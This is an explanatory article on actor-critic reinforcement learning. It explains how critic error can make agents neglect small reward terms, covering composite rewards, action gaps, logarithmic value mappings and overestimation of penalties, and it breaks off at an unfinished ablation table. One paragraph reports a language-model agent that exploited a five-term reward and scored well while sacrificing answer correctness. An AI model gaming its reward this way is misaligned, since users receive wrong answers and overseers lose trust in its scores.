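# Reward-term neglect in actor-critic learning: how critic error makes agents ignore parts of their reward

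## How does an agent learn from a reward made of several terms?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Designers usually want the agent to do several things well, so they often build the reward by adding up signals, each multiplied by its own weight. For example, the signals might be a bonus for progress, a small penalty for using energy and a large penalty for a collision. Each signal is called a reward term, and the weighted sum is called the composite reward.

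An agent whose reward has several terms can end up pursuing some and hardly responding to others. Often the terms' weights explain the difference. But the agent learns from a critic, a network that estimates future reward, and the critic's errors can affect one term more than another. Reward-term neglect occurs when such errors make a term influence behaviour less than its weight warrants.

### A robot that pays for its energy

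In *Walker2D*, for example, a simulated task from Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, a two-legged robot with seven body parts and six joints has to walk to the right. The agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, as a list of 17 numbers: the height of the torso, the angles of the torso and joints, and the matching velocities. Its action is a set of six torques, one per joint, each between −1 and 1. Training changes the policy, which is the rule that turns states into actions.

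At every step of 0.008 seconds, the robot earns 1 point for being upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. The last term penalizes large torques as a proxy for energy use. The episode ends when the torso sinks below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian, and otherwise after 1,000 steps.

A good policy has to look further ahead than one step, because lunging forward pays well now and badly after the fall. Reinforcement learning handles this by adding up future rewards with a discount: a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, where $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for a bit more than a third, and the discounted weights of all future steps add up to 100. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted sum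 of reward after taking that action in a given state and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ is a state and $a$ is an action. Suppose the robot moves steadily at 1.5 metres per second and every torque has a constant magnitude of 0.6. The squared torques sum to 2.16, so the reward per step is 1 + 1.5 − 0.00216 and the Q-value is about 249.8 (ignoring the time limit).

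### One update, step by step

If an agent had the right Q-values, it could take the action with the highest one. For six continuous torques, finding that action means solving an optimisation problem 125 times per simulated second. Limiting each torque to a few settings still leaves many actions to compare. A seven-jointed arm with only three settings per joint has 2,187. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) therefore used two networks in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*. The actor outputs an action for each state. The critic estimates the Q-value of a state and an action, and the actor learns from the critic. One round of their algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), goes as follows.

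The agent takes the action the actor chooses, plus some random noise so that it tries new things, and stores the resulting transition in a replay buffer. A transition consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The buffer in DDPG held a million transitions and discarded the oldest when full. The algorithm then draws a small random batch from the buffer, 64 transitions in most of these experiments.

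For each transition in the batch it computes a target for the critic:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \mu'(s'))$$

The reward $r$ comes from the buffer. The rest of the target is an estimate based on the value of the next state $s'$, which is supplied by $\mu'$ and $Q'$, slowly changing copies of the actor and the critic. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. The difference between the target and the critic's current estimate is the temporal-difference (TD) error. If the critic gives 246 for the robot's present state and action, the reward is 2.498 and the copies give 250 for the next state, the target is 2.498 + 0.99 × 250, or about 250, and the TD error is about 4. A gradient step on the critic's parameters reduces the squared TD error across the batch.

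The algorithm then computes how the critic's output would change if each torque changed slightly, and adjusts the actor's parameters to shift its torques in the direction that increases that output. Finally, it moves the slow copies a small fraction of the way towards the current networks (a thousandth in DDPG), so that the targets don't change quickly as the networks are trained.

The critic can learn about the current policy from old data. The transitions in the buffer come from earlier versions of the policy, but the target uses the action the current actor would take in the next state. This is called off-policy learning, and it needs much less data because each transition can be used in many updates. However, the critic has to estimate the value of actions that the earlier policies may never have tried.

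It can do so because of function approximation: one network with shared parameters represents the values of all states and actions, and fitting it to some of them changes its estimates for the rest. Without this the robot would have to learn each of infinitely many postures separately. With it, the critic is never quite right. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, pointed out that every update leaves some TD error behind, and that these leftovers accumulate through bootstrapping. Writing $\delta_t$ for the leftover at step $t$, they showed that the critic ends up estimating

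$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t (r_t - \delta_t)\Big]$$

which is the expected return minus a discounted sum of future errors. A gradient step also reduces the error only on its own small batch, and carries no guarantee about anything outside it. Lillicrap and colleagues had already noted that neural networks remove the convergence guarantees of simpler methods. They also compared their critics' estimates with the returns that test episodes brought. On easy tasks the two matched well. On harder ones the estimates were worse, and the agents still learned good policies, so a decent total score is weak evidence that the critic is accurate.

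Two successors of DDPG, TD3 and SAC, appeared in 2018 and keep the same loop. TD3 (Fujimoto and colleagues) trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target, to counter overestimation bias (the upward error that comes from choosing actions by maximising noisy estimates). It also updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, and adds a little noise to the action in the target so that the actor cannot exploit a narrow spike in the critic's estimates. SAC, or soft actor-critic, also uses the lower of two critics' estimates, but its actor outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the agent earns a bonus for keeping that distribution spread out. A parameter called the temperature sets how much the bonus counts against the reward. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes SAC in full.

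Doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in SAC it changes the best policy unless the temperature is doubled too, because the reward grows relative to the entropy bonus. Haarnoja and colleagues added a procedure that automatically tunes the temperature towards a target level of randomness, which largely removes the need to set it by hand.

The recipe is still current. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches the three algorithms together, and *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) presents DDPG as a practical method for physical systems with continuous controls. Newer work tends to change parts of the loop. For example, *CARE-VI* (2026) changes only the next-state value in the target, not the actor's objective.

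### Adding up the terms

Nearly every reward in this literature combines several terms. In the physical control tasks of Lillicrap and colleagues, each reward included a small penalty for action, and the walking tasks also penalised hard impacts. When Haarnoja and colleagues trained a real four-legged robot to walk in about two hours, they rewarded forward speed and penalised large angular accelerations. They found they also had to penalise pitching and tucking the front legs under the body, because these were the most frequent reasons someone had to reset the robot.

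In symbols, a composite reward with $m$ terms is

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

where $R_i$ is a term and $w_i$ its weight. The terms themselves can be as complicated as the designer likes; only the adding up has to be linear. For a fixed policy the Q-value then splits in the same way. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the proof, which is short. Put the sum in place of $R$ in the definition of the Q-value, and swap the order of the two sums, so that the sum over terms is on the outside and the sum over time on the inside. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the weights are constants, so they come out in front:

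$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_i w_i R_i\Big] = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

Each $Q_i^\pi$ is a term Q-value, the discounted future sum of one reward term under the policy trained on the composite reward. For the robot with the steady gait, being upright contributes 100, forward speed 150, and energy about −0.2, which add up to the earlier total of 249.8.

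The proof requires a fixed policy because every expectation in it is taken over the same future behaviour. If the best achievable value of each term were computed separately, the values would come from different policies. The best policy for speed is to sprint and the best policy for energy is to apply no torque, so no single policy can achieve the sum of the two values. Similarly, the formula can be used to re-score the current policy under new weights immediately, but training on those weights produces a different policy with different term Q-values. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore gives its critic the weights as an input, even though the critic predicts unweighted returns.

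SAC fits the same scheme if its randomness bonus is treated as one more reward term, as MacGlashan and colleagues do. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, also treats the bonus this way.

### What reaches the actor

The actor never receives the terms. In DDPG and TD3, the direction in which its parameters $\phi$ move is the average, over states in the batch, of

$$\nabla_a Q_\theta(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\;\nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s)$$

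The first factor is the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action, and the second is the effect of the actor's parameters on that action. Neither factor contains any $R_i$ or $w_i$, so the reward affects the actor only through the critic. This is also true in SAC, which adds a contribution from its randomness bonus.

The critic usually gets just one number per step. mjlab's *Rewards*, the documentation of a current robot-training library, describes a reward manager that multiplies each term by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum to the training code. The totals for individual terms go to a log. Gymnasium likewise returns the walker's terms as side information. The standard agent does not use these separate numbers. *Strategy Masking* (2025) criticizes scalar rewards and values for hiding what each factor contributes to the agent's estimates.

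The reward terms don't have to be merged into a single number before the agent learns from them. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Walker2D* uses the same robot but returns forward speed and control cost as two numbers. Adding them with weights of 1 and 0.001 recovers the original task. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) keeps the terms in the replay buffer and recomputes the reward under varied weights during training, which improved performance on the original reward by around 10% across 23 control tasks. An agent can also learn a separate value estimate for each term, though its actor is still trained to increase their weighted sum.

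The actor follows the critic's slope, so the size of a term Q-value is a poor guide to its effect on the actor. Being upright contributes 100 points to the robot's Q-value, but this contribution is nearly the same for all torques that keep the robot upright. The energy term is tiny but changes with every choice of torque. An exact critic's slope would reflect both facts, whereas a learned critic's slope depends on its training and may not.

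### When a term counts as neglected

A learned critic neglects a reward term if replacing the critic with an exact one would make the agent's behaviour respond more to that term, with the reward, the weights and the actor unchanged. An exact critic returns the true Q-value of the current policy for every state and action.

Raising the walker's energy weight from 0.001 to 0.1, for example, increases the energy penalty on the gait with torques of 0.6 to 21.6 points of Q-value. If a gait with torques of 0.4 is just as fast and stable, its penalty is 9.6 points, so its Q-value is 12 points higher. Energy is a neglected term if training with an exact critic would find this gentler gait but training with the learned critic stays at 0.6.

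Fujimoto and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study overestimation of the whole reward. They compared the actor's update under the learned critic with a hypothetical update under the true value function, which is unknown during training. One can estimate a given policy's true values by running the policy and adding up the reward it earns; they averaged over 1,000 episodes. Comparing whole training runs is harder because the two agents gather different experience after their updates first differ, so the final gap between them combines the original error with its later effects. A comparison at one fixed policy avoids this problem but reveals less about where training will end. Even with an exact critic, an agent can settle in a mediocre gait because every small change makes things worse, but that training failure would not be neglect in this sense.

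The comparison also separates neglect from other causes that are easy to confuse with it when watching the robot. At the default weight of 0.001, the walker loses 0.006 points per step for applying all six torques at full strength, and gains 1 point for being upright. A robot that thrashes its legs under that reward may be doing what the designer asked for, because the weight is so low, and an exact critic would barely reduce the thrashing. The terms can also truly conflict. If walking faster takes more torque, the best policy uses some extra energy to gain speed, and an exact critic would lead to the same trade. MacGlashan and colleagues list "imbalanced" objectives as one possible reason why an agent fails, alongside poor exploration, missing information in the state and networks that are too small.

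An agent can also neglect a term because the reward is poorly designed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language-model agent trained on a weighted sum of five terms, one of which was the correctness of the answer. The model could score well on the other terms whether or not its answer was correct, and it exploited this at the expense of correctness. The fault was in the sum, and a better estimate of future reward would, if anything, have helped the model find the loophole sooner.

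"Reward-term neglect" is a descriptive label, as the literature has no agreed name for the problem. Fujimoto and colleagues write about function approximation error without splitting it by reward term. MacGlashan and colleagues measure each term's "influence" on the actor's update, but low influence can be either justified or a symptom of neglect. *SLAC* deals with value estimates that pick up spurious correlations between a term and actions that don't affect it. *DrugR* (2026), on language models that modify drug molecules, uses "objective domination and starvation" to describe fast-improving objectives that overwhelm slower ones. It attributes this to differences in reward scale and learning speed, so the problem it describes overlaps only partly with critic error.

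## How can an error in the critic drown out a small reward term?

A reward term can steer an agent only through the differences it makes between actions. Whatever a term adds equally to two actions, like the walker's credit for being upright, cancels out of the comparison. For two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state, the difference in Q-value splits by term just as the Q-value does:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)-Q^\pi(s,b)=\sum_i w_i\big[Q_i^\pi(s,a)-Q_i^\pi(s,b)\big]$$

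When $a$ is the best action and $b$ the next best, the left side is the action gap, and each summand on the right is one reward term's contribution to it. A learned critic estimates the gap with some error. A term that contributes much less than that error has little effect on which action the critic ranks higher.

These contributions can be very small. With an energy weight of 0.1, the walker's gentler gait was worth 12 points more, but those points build up over many steps, and an action gap reflects a change in only one. Lowering the torques from 0.6 to 0.4 for one step saves 0.1 × (2.16 − 0.96) = 0.12 points, ignoring any effect on later steps, compared with a total Q-value of about 228. At Gymnasium's default weight, the saving is 0.0012 points.

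Small gaps are common in control tasks because each action lasts only a moment. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that as time steps shrink, any one action has less effect on the return, until the Q-value depends on the state alone. In its experiments, standard Q-learning methods performed worse with shorter steps, although quicker reactions should in principle help an agent.

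Video games have the same imbalance. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that an agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest had an average action gap of about 0.04 and an average state value of about 15. With gaps that small, a little noise in the updates can reorder the actions and make the policy switch abruptly. An error that shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount doesn't change their order, so a critic's estimates can be off by several points and still rank the right action first, as long as the error in the differences between actions is small enough.

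### Equal errors, unequal effects

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the critic's error in the difference between two actions is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. In one state, the better action is ahead by 1.0 because it makes more progress. The critic ranks the two actions correctly unless its error is below −1.0, which is two standard deviations from the mean, so the ranking is correct 97.7% of the time. In another state, both actions make the same progress, but one is ahead by 0.05 because it uses less energy. An error below −0.05, only a tenth of a standard deviation from the mean, reverses this ranking, so it is correct only 54% of the time. To rank the actions as reliably by energy as by progress, the critic would need an error with a standard deviation of 0.025, one-twentieth of its current value.

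Progress is tied in the second state, so no trade-off can justify the wrong choice.

*Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) uses the action gap to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly with inaccurate value estimates. With two actions, the agent picks the better one whenever the error in each estimate is below half the gap between their values, and further accuracy in that state makes no difference. In an experiment on a chain of 500 states, the loss in performance shrank almost twice as fast as the error in the values, on a logarithmic scale. The proof covers problems with two actions and gives the fastest improvement where near-ties are rare, but near-ties are normal when only a minor reward term separates the two actions.

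Farahmand also pointed out that if the gap is negligible, choosing the wrong action loses little reward. This is a fair objection to worrying about small terms, at least if the weights express what the designer wants. But small losses add up over many steps. If the agent faces the 0.05 energy gap at every step and chooses wrongly 46% of the time, it loses 0.46 × 0.05 × 100 = 2.3 points of discounted reward with $\gamma = 0.99$. Choosing at random would lose 2.5 points, so the agent gets only 8% of the possible improvement over chance, even though its total score barely suffers.

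### A close fit can leave a term out

More training might seem to be the cure, because an exact critic would also have the lowest loss. The trouble is how little the loss changes when a small term is missing. Suppose the critic has to fit a target of

$$y = 10f + 0.1g$$

where $f$ and $g$ are uncorrelated quantities, each with a variance of 1. The variance of the target is 100 + 0.01. A critic that outputs $10f$ and omits $g$ altogether therefore explains 100/100.01, or 99.99%, of the variance. Its mean squared error is 0.01, the same as that of a critic which includes $g$ but outputs $9.9f$ instead of $10f$. In terms of the loss, learning $g$ from scratch is worth no more than correcting a 1% error in $f$.

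With enough capacity, clean targets and unlimited training, the critic would learn $g$ by minimizing the loss. With noisy targets, it needs far more data to learn $g$ than $f$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, estimating the coefficient 0.1 to within a standard error of 0.05 takes about 10,000 independent samples. One sample gives the same relative precision for the coefficient 10.

Whether the omission matters depends on what $f$ is. If $f$ changes strongly with the action, an actor that follows $f$ alone will do nearly as well as one that follows the whole target. But $f$ might be mostly a matter of the state, like the walker's credit for being upright. If $f$ doesn't depend on the action at all, the slope that should guide the actor is

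$$\nabla_a y = 0.1\,\nabla_a g$$

The critic has then explained 99.99% of the variance and learned nothing about which action to take.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, studied this mismatch between what the critic learns and what the actor uses. They proved that in algorithms like DDPG and TD3, the error in the actor's gradient is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\Big\|\nabla_a\big(Q^\pi(s,a)-\hat Q(s,a)\big)\Big\|$$

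where $\hat Q$ is the learned critic and $L$ is a constant that depends on the actor. The bound involves the error in the slope, which can be large when the error in the value is small. For example, an error of $0.01\sin(100a)$ is never more than a hundredth of a point, but its slope reaches 1. At a torque of 0.6 and a weight of 0.1, the slope of the walker's immediate energy cost is only 0.12 for each joint.

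To see how well critics learn the slope in practice, D'Oro and Jaśkowski trained two critics for a fixed, randomly initialised actor on Pendulum, a simple control task. One critic learned in the usual way, by reducing TD error, and the other also reduced the slope of the TD error. The second critic's predictions of the true slopes became steadily more accurate, while the first critic failed completely to predict them. Their full algorithm, MAGE, uses a learned model of the environment to work out how an action affects the target. On a set of simulated control tasks, it learned at least as fast as an otherwise identical version with the ordinary loss, though training took about twice as long. MAGE still needs the ordinary TD error in its loss, because training on the slope alone tended to get stuck in degenerate solutions.

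The Pendulum result comes from four runs on one easy task. D'Oro and Jaśkowski found it surprising that ordinary agents learn reasonable policies from such poor slopes. Evidently a bad estimate can keep enough of the strong signals to be useful. They measured only the total reward, so the experiment doesn't show which terms were lost.

### Where the error comes from

Limited capacity is the most obvious source of critic error, though often not the main one. A network with too few parameters to represent the whole Q-value gets the lowest squared error by representing whatever varies most, so it tends to neglect a small reward term, which varies little. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, found that ordinary deep networks on standard benchmarks could satisfy the Bellman equation they were trained on almost exactly and still be far from the true values.

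The reason lies in the bootstrapped target. Write $\Delta$ for the value error, the critic's estimate minus the true Q-value, and $\epsilon$ for the Bellman error, which is the estimate minus its average target. Then

$$\epsilon(s,a)=\Delta(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

If the critic's estimates for this state and the next are wrong in the same direction, most of the mistake cancels out of the Bellman error. Suppose the walker's critic is right about posture and speed but leaves out energy. At an energy weight of 0.1 and torques of 0.6, its estimates are too high by 21.6 points everywhere, but its Bellman error is only 21.6 − 0.99 × 21.6, or about 0.22. This is because the target includes the energy cost of only one step, and the rest has to come from the critic's estimate for the next state, which leaves energy out.

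In general, with $\gamma = 0.99$ an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error of anything from about 0.5 to 100. The 2022 paper also compared three ways of training a critic for a fixed policy, using a million transitions from that policy. One method minimised the Bellman error directly. Another held the target fixed between updates, as most current algorithms more or less do. The last fitted the returns that the policy had actually earned. The direct method had the lowest Bellman error, but the order of the methods by value error was different, and the mismatch grew worse with data from other policies. A falling critic loss is therefore weak evidence that a small term has found its way into the estimate. (The constant 21.6 points would not mislead the actor by themselves, since they affect all actions equally. The harm comes from the part that should vary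 with torque.)

The critic's error also depends on what is in the replay buffer. The loss is an average over stored transitions, so a kind of state that makes up 1% of the buffer gets 1% of the weight in the fit, even if it is the only kind in which some reward term distinguishes between actions. States and actions missing from the buffer get no weight. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues gave a minimal example with two states and a reward of zero everywhere, where the data contain only the step from the first state to the second. A critic can assign any value $C$ to the first state and $C/\gamma$ to the second and have zero Bellman error on the data, although both true values are zero. Similarly, if a walker has always used large torques, its critic can only estimate the value of small ones by generalising from large ones.

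### Do the errors average out?

An actor makes many thousands of updates, each averaged over a batch of states, and this averaging cancels some of the critic's random error. If the 0.5-point error in the earlier example were drawn afresh each time, averaging 400 independent comparisons would reduce it to 0.025 and give the 0.05 energy gap the right sign 97.7% of the time. But real critics change slowly, so their errors in successive updates are similar and cancel less quickly. Some of the noise also turns into overestimation bias, which averaging doesn't remove.

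Averaging over more updates removes noise from the critic's estimates, but not systematic error. Suppose the network's shared parameters make it favour the wasteful action by 0.3 points every time. The energy-saving action, which is really 0.05 points better, then appears 0.25 points worse, and further updates make the actor more likely to choose the wasteful one. The same bias against the action that makes more progress would reduce its lead from 1.0 to 0.7 points, so the actor would still choose it.

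Wang, Lin and Zhang (2023), in *Warm-Start Actor-Critic*, formalised this distinction. They analysed agents that start from a previously trained policy, and split the combined error of the actor and critic updates into bias and noise that averages to zero. Without bias, the expected distance from the best policy's values shrinks faster and faster, provided the agent starts close enough. With bias, each update adds an error that doesn't vanish, and their lower bounds show that the final policy can remain worse than the best one even after a good start. Unlimited samples remove the critic's sampling error but not its error from bootstrapping after a limited number of steps. The theory assumes that the critic is linear in a given set of features, so its results suggest what happens in deep networks but don't prove it. Like the other work so far, it treats the reward as a single number.

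### Action gaps of very different sizes

*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) studies the discount factor $\gamma$ and describes a related problem. A low discount factor is sometimes the better choice. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent has only 12 steps to collect two objects. With a high discount factor, it takes a long route to the larger one first and runs out of time. But low discount factors tend to fail when rewards are rare and the agent uses function approximation. The usual explanation was that they make action gaps too small.

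One experiment tests this on a chain of 50 states with an exit at each end. The agent can move left or right, but each move has some probability of going the wrong way. Only the exits give a reward, and the best policy is to go left everywhere. An agent scores 1 if it prefers left in all 50 states, and 0 otherwise. The value function is a linear combination of features, each of which covers 1, 2, 3 or 5 neighbouring states. When each feature covers one state, every state has its own value, but with wider features an update to one state's value also changes its neighbours' values. In all cases the features can represent the correct values exactly. Training repeatedly sweeps over every state and action, which rules out poor exploration as a cause of failure.

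With a separate value for each state, the agent did well at every discount factor. With wider features, its performance after 100,000 sweeps dropped sharply when the discount factor fell below a threshold, which was higher the wider the features were. This happened even though a perfect solution was available to the learner.

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested the usual explanation in two ways. They multiplied all rewards by 100, which makes every action gap 100 times larger and should have helped if small gaps were the cause. They also added rewards that raised all Q-values by 100, which makes the gaps much smaller relative to the values. Neither change made a significant difference.

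Their own hypothesis was that the gaps differ too much from state to state. In a version of the chain with no random moves and a reward of 1 at the left exit only, the gap in a state $n$ steps from that exit is $\gamma^{n-1}(1-\gamma^2)$, except at the far end. Forty states further away, the gap is smaller by a factor of $\gamma^{40}$. That leaves about two-thirds of it when $\gamma = 0.99$, but less than a trillionth when $\gamma = 0.5$. To measure the spread, they defined the action-gap deviation

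$$\kappa = \mathrm{SD}_{s}\big[\log_{10} \mathrm{AG}(s)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{AG}(s)$ is the action gap in state $s$ and the standard deviation runs over all states with a gap above zero. In the simplified chain $\kappa$ is about 4.3 at $\gamma = 0.5$, so gaps typically lie several powers of ten apart. Multiplying the rewards by 100 adds 2 to every logarithm and leaves $\kappa$ as it was, and raising all the values leaves the gaps themselves unchanged. The hypothesis is therefore consistent with both failed tests.

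They suggested, as a possible explanation, that minimising squared error pushes the errors towards a similar size across all states, whereas the agent needs much smaller errors where the gaps are small. They said this explanation needed further experiments.

The same reasoning plausibly applies to reward terms, since progress and energy can produce gaps of very different sizes under one loss. This is an inference, because the chain experiment compared states, not terms. If it holds, multiplying the whole reward by a constant shouldn't fix the neglect of one term, because the large gaps and their errors grow along with the small ones. The result also suggests some caution about comparisons like 0.04 against 15 in Seaquest, since a large value that is the same everywhere may be easy to learn and do no harm, while one that varies from state to state, like $10f$ in the earlier example, is harder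 to fit.

### Learning values on a logarithmic scale

To test the hypothesis, van Seijen and colleagues needed to even out the gaps without changing the best policy. Their method, logarithmic Q-learning, stores values after applying the mapping

$$f(x) = c\ln(x+\gamma^k)+d$$

The constants $c$ and $d$ stretch and shift the scale. The constant $k$ sets the smallest value the agent can represent accurately, which is roughly the value of a reward of 1 that is $k$ steps away. In its simplest form, each update converts the stored estimate for the next state back to an ordinary value and adds the reward as usual. It then maps the resulting target to the logarithmic scale and averages it with the old estimate.

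The mapping works because a logarithm turns ratios into differences. In the simplified chain, the values of the two actions are $\gamma^{n-1}$ and $\gamma^{n+1}$. If $\gamma^k$ is small enough to ignore, the gap between their logarithms is $-2\ln\gamma$ at every distance from the exit.

Averaging on a logarithmic scale underestimates the value of random outcomes. If an action returns 1 or 0.01 with equal probability, its true value is 0.505, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.1. The full method therefore averages in two stages. It first moves the value on the ordinary scale a fraction $\beta_{reg}$ of the way towards the target, then moves the stored logarithm a fraction $\beta_{log}$ of the way towards the logarithm of the result. Since negative numbers have no logarithm, it also keeps separate estimates for positive and negative rewards and subtracts one from the other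 to choose actions. Van Seijen and colleagues proved that the method converges to the correct values when each state-action pair has its own estimates.

On the full chain, logarithmic Q-learning removed the failure at low discount factors for all feature widths. This supports the hypothesis, but the mapping evened out the gaps only in the estimate for positive rewards. The agent did well even though the gaps for negative rewards stayed uneven. The proposed explanation is that avoiding a penalty usually requires looking only a few steps ahead.

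They also added the mapping to DQN, a deep Q-learning algorithm for discrete actions that has no separate actor, and compared the new version, LogDQN, with the original on 55 Atari games. LogDQN worked best with a discount factor of 0.96, and DQN with 0.99. They reported strong results at 0.96 but doubted that the discount factor alone explained them. Much lower discount factors, such as 0.5, did not improve performance on the six games they used for tuning, perhaps because DQN's other settings were unsuited to such low values. The Atari results show that the mapping can be useful in deep networks, but they are weaker evidence than the chain results about why it helps.

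Two of the three, Fatemi and Tavakoli, later proved convergence for a wide class of mappings in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The earlier proof required $\beta_{reg}$ to shrink to zero, although the Atari experiments had kept it constant. The new proof allows a constant $\beta_{reg}$ as long as the other step size shrinks suitably.

They also explained why LogDQN does badly in games like Skiing, which gives a reward at every step and so has large returns. A logarithm is nearly flat at large values, so the agent becomes insensitive to changes in return. Their remedy, LogLinDQN, uses the logarithm for values up to about 1 and a straight line above that. Across the 55 games, it generally beat the worse of DQN and LogDQN in each game and was competitive with the better one.

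For a reward like the walker's, neither mapping would make the energy term stand out much more. The walker earns reward at every step, and its Q-value is in the hundreds. A more basic problem is that a mapping of the total scales all the small differences within a state by about the same factor. It can even out the gaps between states, but it hardly changes the ratio of the energy gap to the progress gap in a given state. Changing that ratio would require treating the terms separately, for instance with a different mapping for each.

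Critic error can drown out small rewards even when they are separated from large ones. Fatemi and Tavakoli considered splitting rewards that range from 0 to 100 into three channels by size, rescaling the rewards in each channel to at most 1, and adding the channels back together with weights of 1, 10 and 100. They warned that a small error in a channel with a large weight can overshadow the lower channels. For example, an error of 0.01 in the top channel changes the total by 1, as much as the largest single reward in the bottom channel.

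## Why are penalties and safety costs easily underestimated?

The actor is trained to choose actions with high estimated value. An estimate can be high because the action is good or because the critic's error happens to be positive, so the actor tends to settle on overrated actions even if the critic's errors average to zero. TD3 was designed to counter this overestimation bias. A penalty enters the reward with a minus sign, so an upward error makes the harm look smaller than it is.

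### Picking the highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose the critic's estimate for each action $a$ is the true value $Q(s,a)$ plus an error $\epsilon_a$ with a mean of zero, and let $a^*$ be the action that is really best. The highest estimate is never below the estimate for $a^*$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a\,(Q(s,a)+\epsilon_a)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a^*)+\epsilon_{a^*}\big]=\max_a Q(s,a)$$

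If two actions are equally good and their value estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the higher estimate is too high by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, or about $0.56\sigma$. With ten equally good actions, the average overestimate is $1.54\sigma$. The bias shrinks when one action is clearly better, because errors then rarely change which action is chosen. It is largest when actions are nearly tied, which is also when a small reward term should determine the choice.

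The bias can be split by reward term. Say the error in each estimate comes from two terms, a collision penalty with a standard deviation of 0.3 and an energy cost with one of 0.1, both after weighting. The variances add up to 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, so $\sigma$ is about 0.316 and the critic overrates the chosen action by about 0.18. The choice depends only on the total error, and on average each term contributes to a given total error in proportion to its variance. The part of the bias that belongs to term $i$ is therefore

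$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}$$

or about 0.16 for collisions and 0.02 for energy. Collisions are only three times as noisy but account for nine tenths of the bias.

Penalties for rare events are likely to be noisy. If an action causes a collision 1% of the time and the penalty for a collision is 100 points, the expected penalty is 1 point. An average over 100 independent tries has a standard error of about 1 point, as large as the expected penalty. In 37% of such samples, no collision occurs and the estimated penalty is zero.

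Bootstrapping turns these errors into wrong rankings. Suppose a risky action leads to a state with two equally good options, where the critic's estimates have the errors above, while a safe action leads to a state whose value the critic estimates accurately. The target for the risky action is about 0.18 points too high. If the risky action is really 0.1 points worse, it looks 0.08 points better on average. If every later state added the same error and nothing corrected it, the bias would build up to nearly 18 points at $\gamma = 0.99$.

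An actor like DDPG's never computes a maximum over all actions, but Fujimoto and colleagues proved in 2018 that following the critic's slope is enough to cause the same bias. Write $\pi_{\text{approx}}$ for the policy after one step along the learned critic's slope and $\pi_{\text{true}}$ for the policy after one step along the true slope. For small enough steps of matched size,

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_\theta(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))]\ge\mathbb{E}[Q_\theta(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))]\ge\mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))]\ge\mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))]$$

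The outer inequalities hold because each policy has moved in the direction that its own value function favours. The middle one is the assumption that the critic doesn't underrate $\pi_{\text{true}}$ on average. Together they imply that the critic overrates the policy it has just produced. When tracked over 10,000 states in the Hopper and Walker2d tasks, DDPG's estimates were clearly too high in both.

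### Taking the lower of two critics

TD3's rule of using the lower of two critics is called clipped double Q-learning. Both critics learn from the target

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}Q'_i(s',\tilde a)$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the slow actor's action with a little noise added. In the example with two equal actions, suppose the actor follows one critic and the other critic has independent errors of the same size. Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates then changes the average error from +0.18 to about −0.09.

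Fujimoto and colleagues first tried milder corrections for overestimation. The usual fix in deep Q-learning was to pick an action with the current network and rate it with a slowly updated copy, but in an actor-critic agent the two networks were too similar for this to help much. Using two actors, each with its own critic, worked better, but some overestimation remained because the critics learned from the same buffer and from each other's estimates. They accepted that taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates may underestimate values, but argued that this does less harm than overestimation, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread the error.

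The ablation shows how much the correction mattered and where. The figures are average returns over ten trials, measured after a million steps.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
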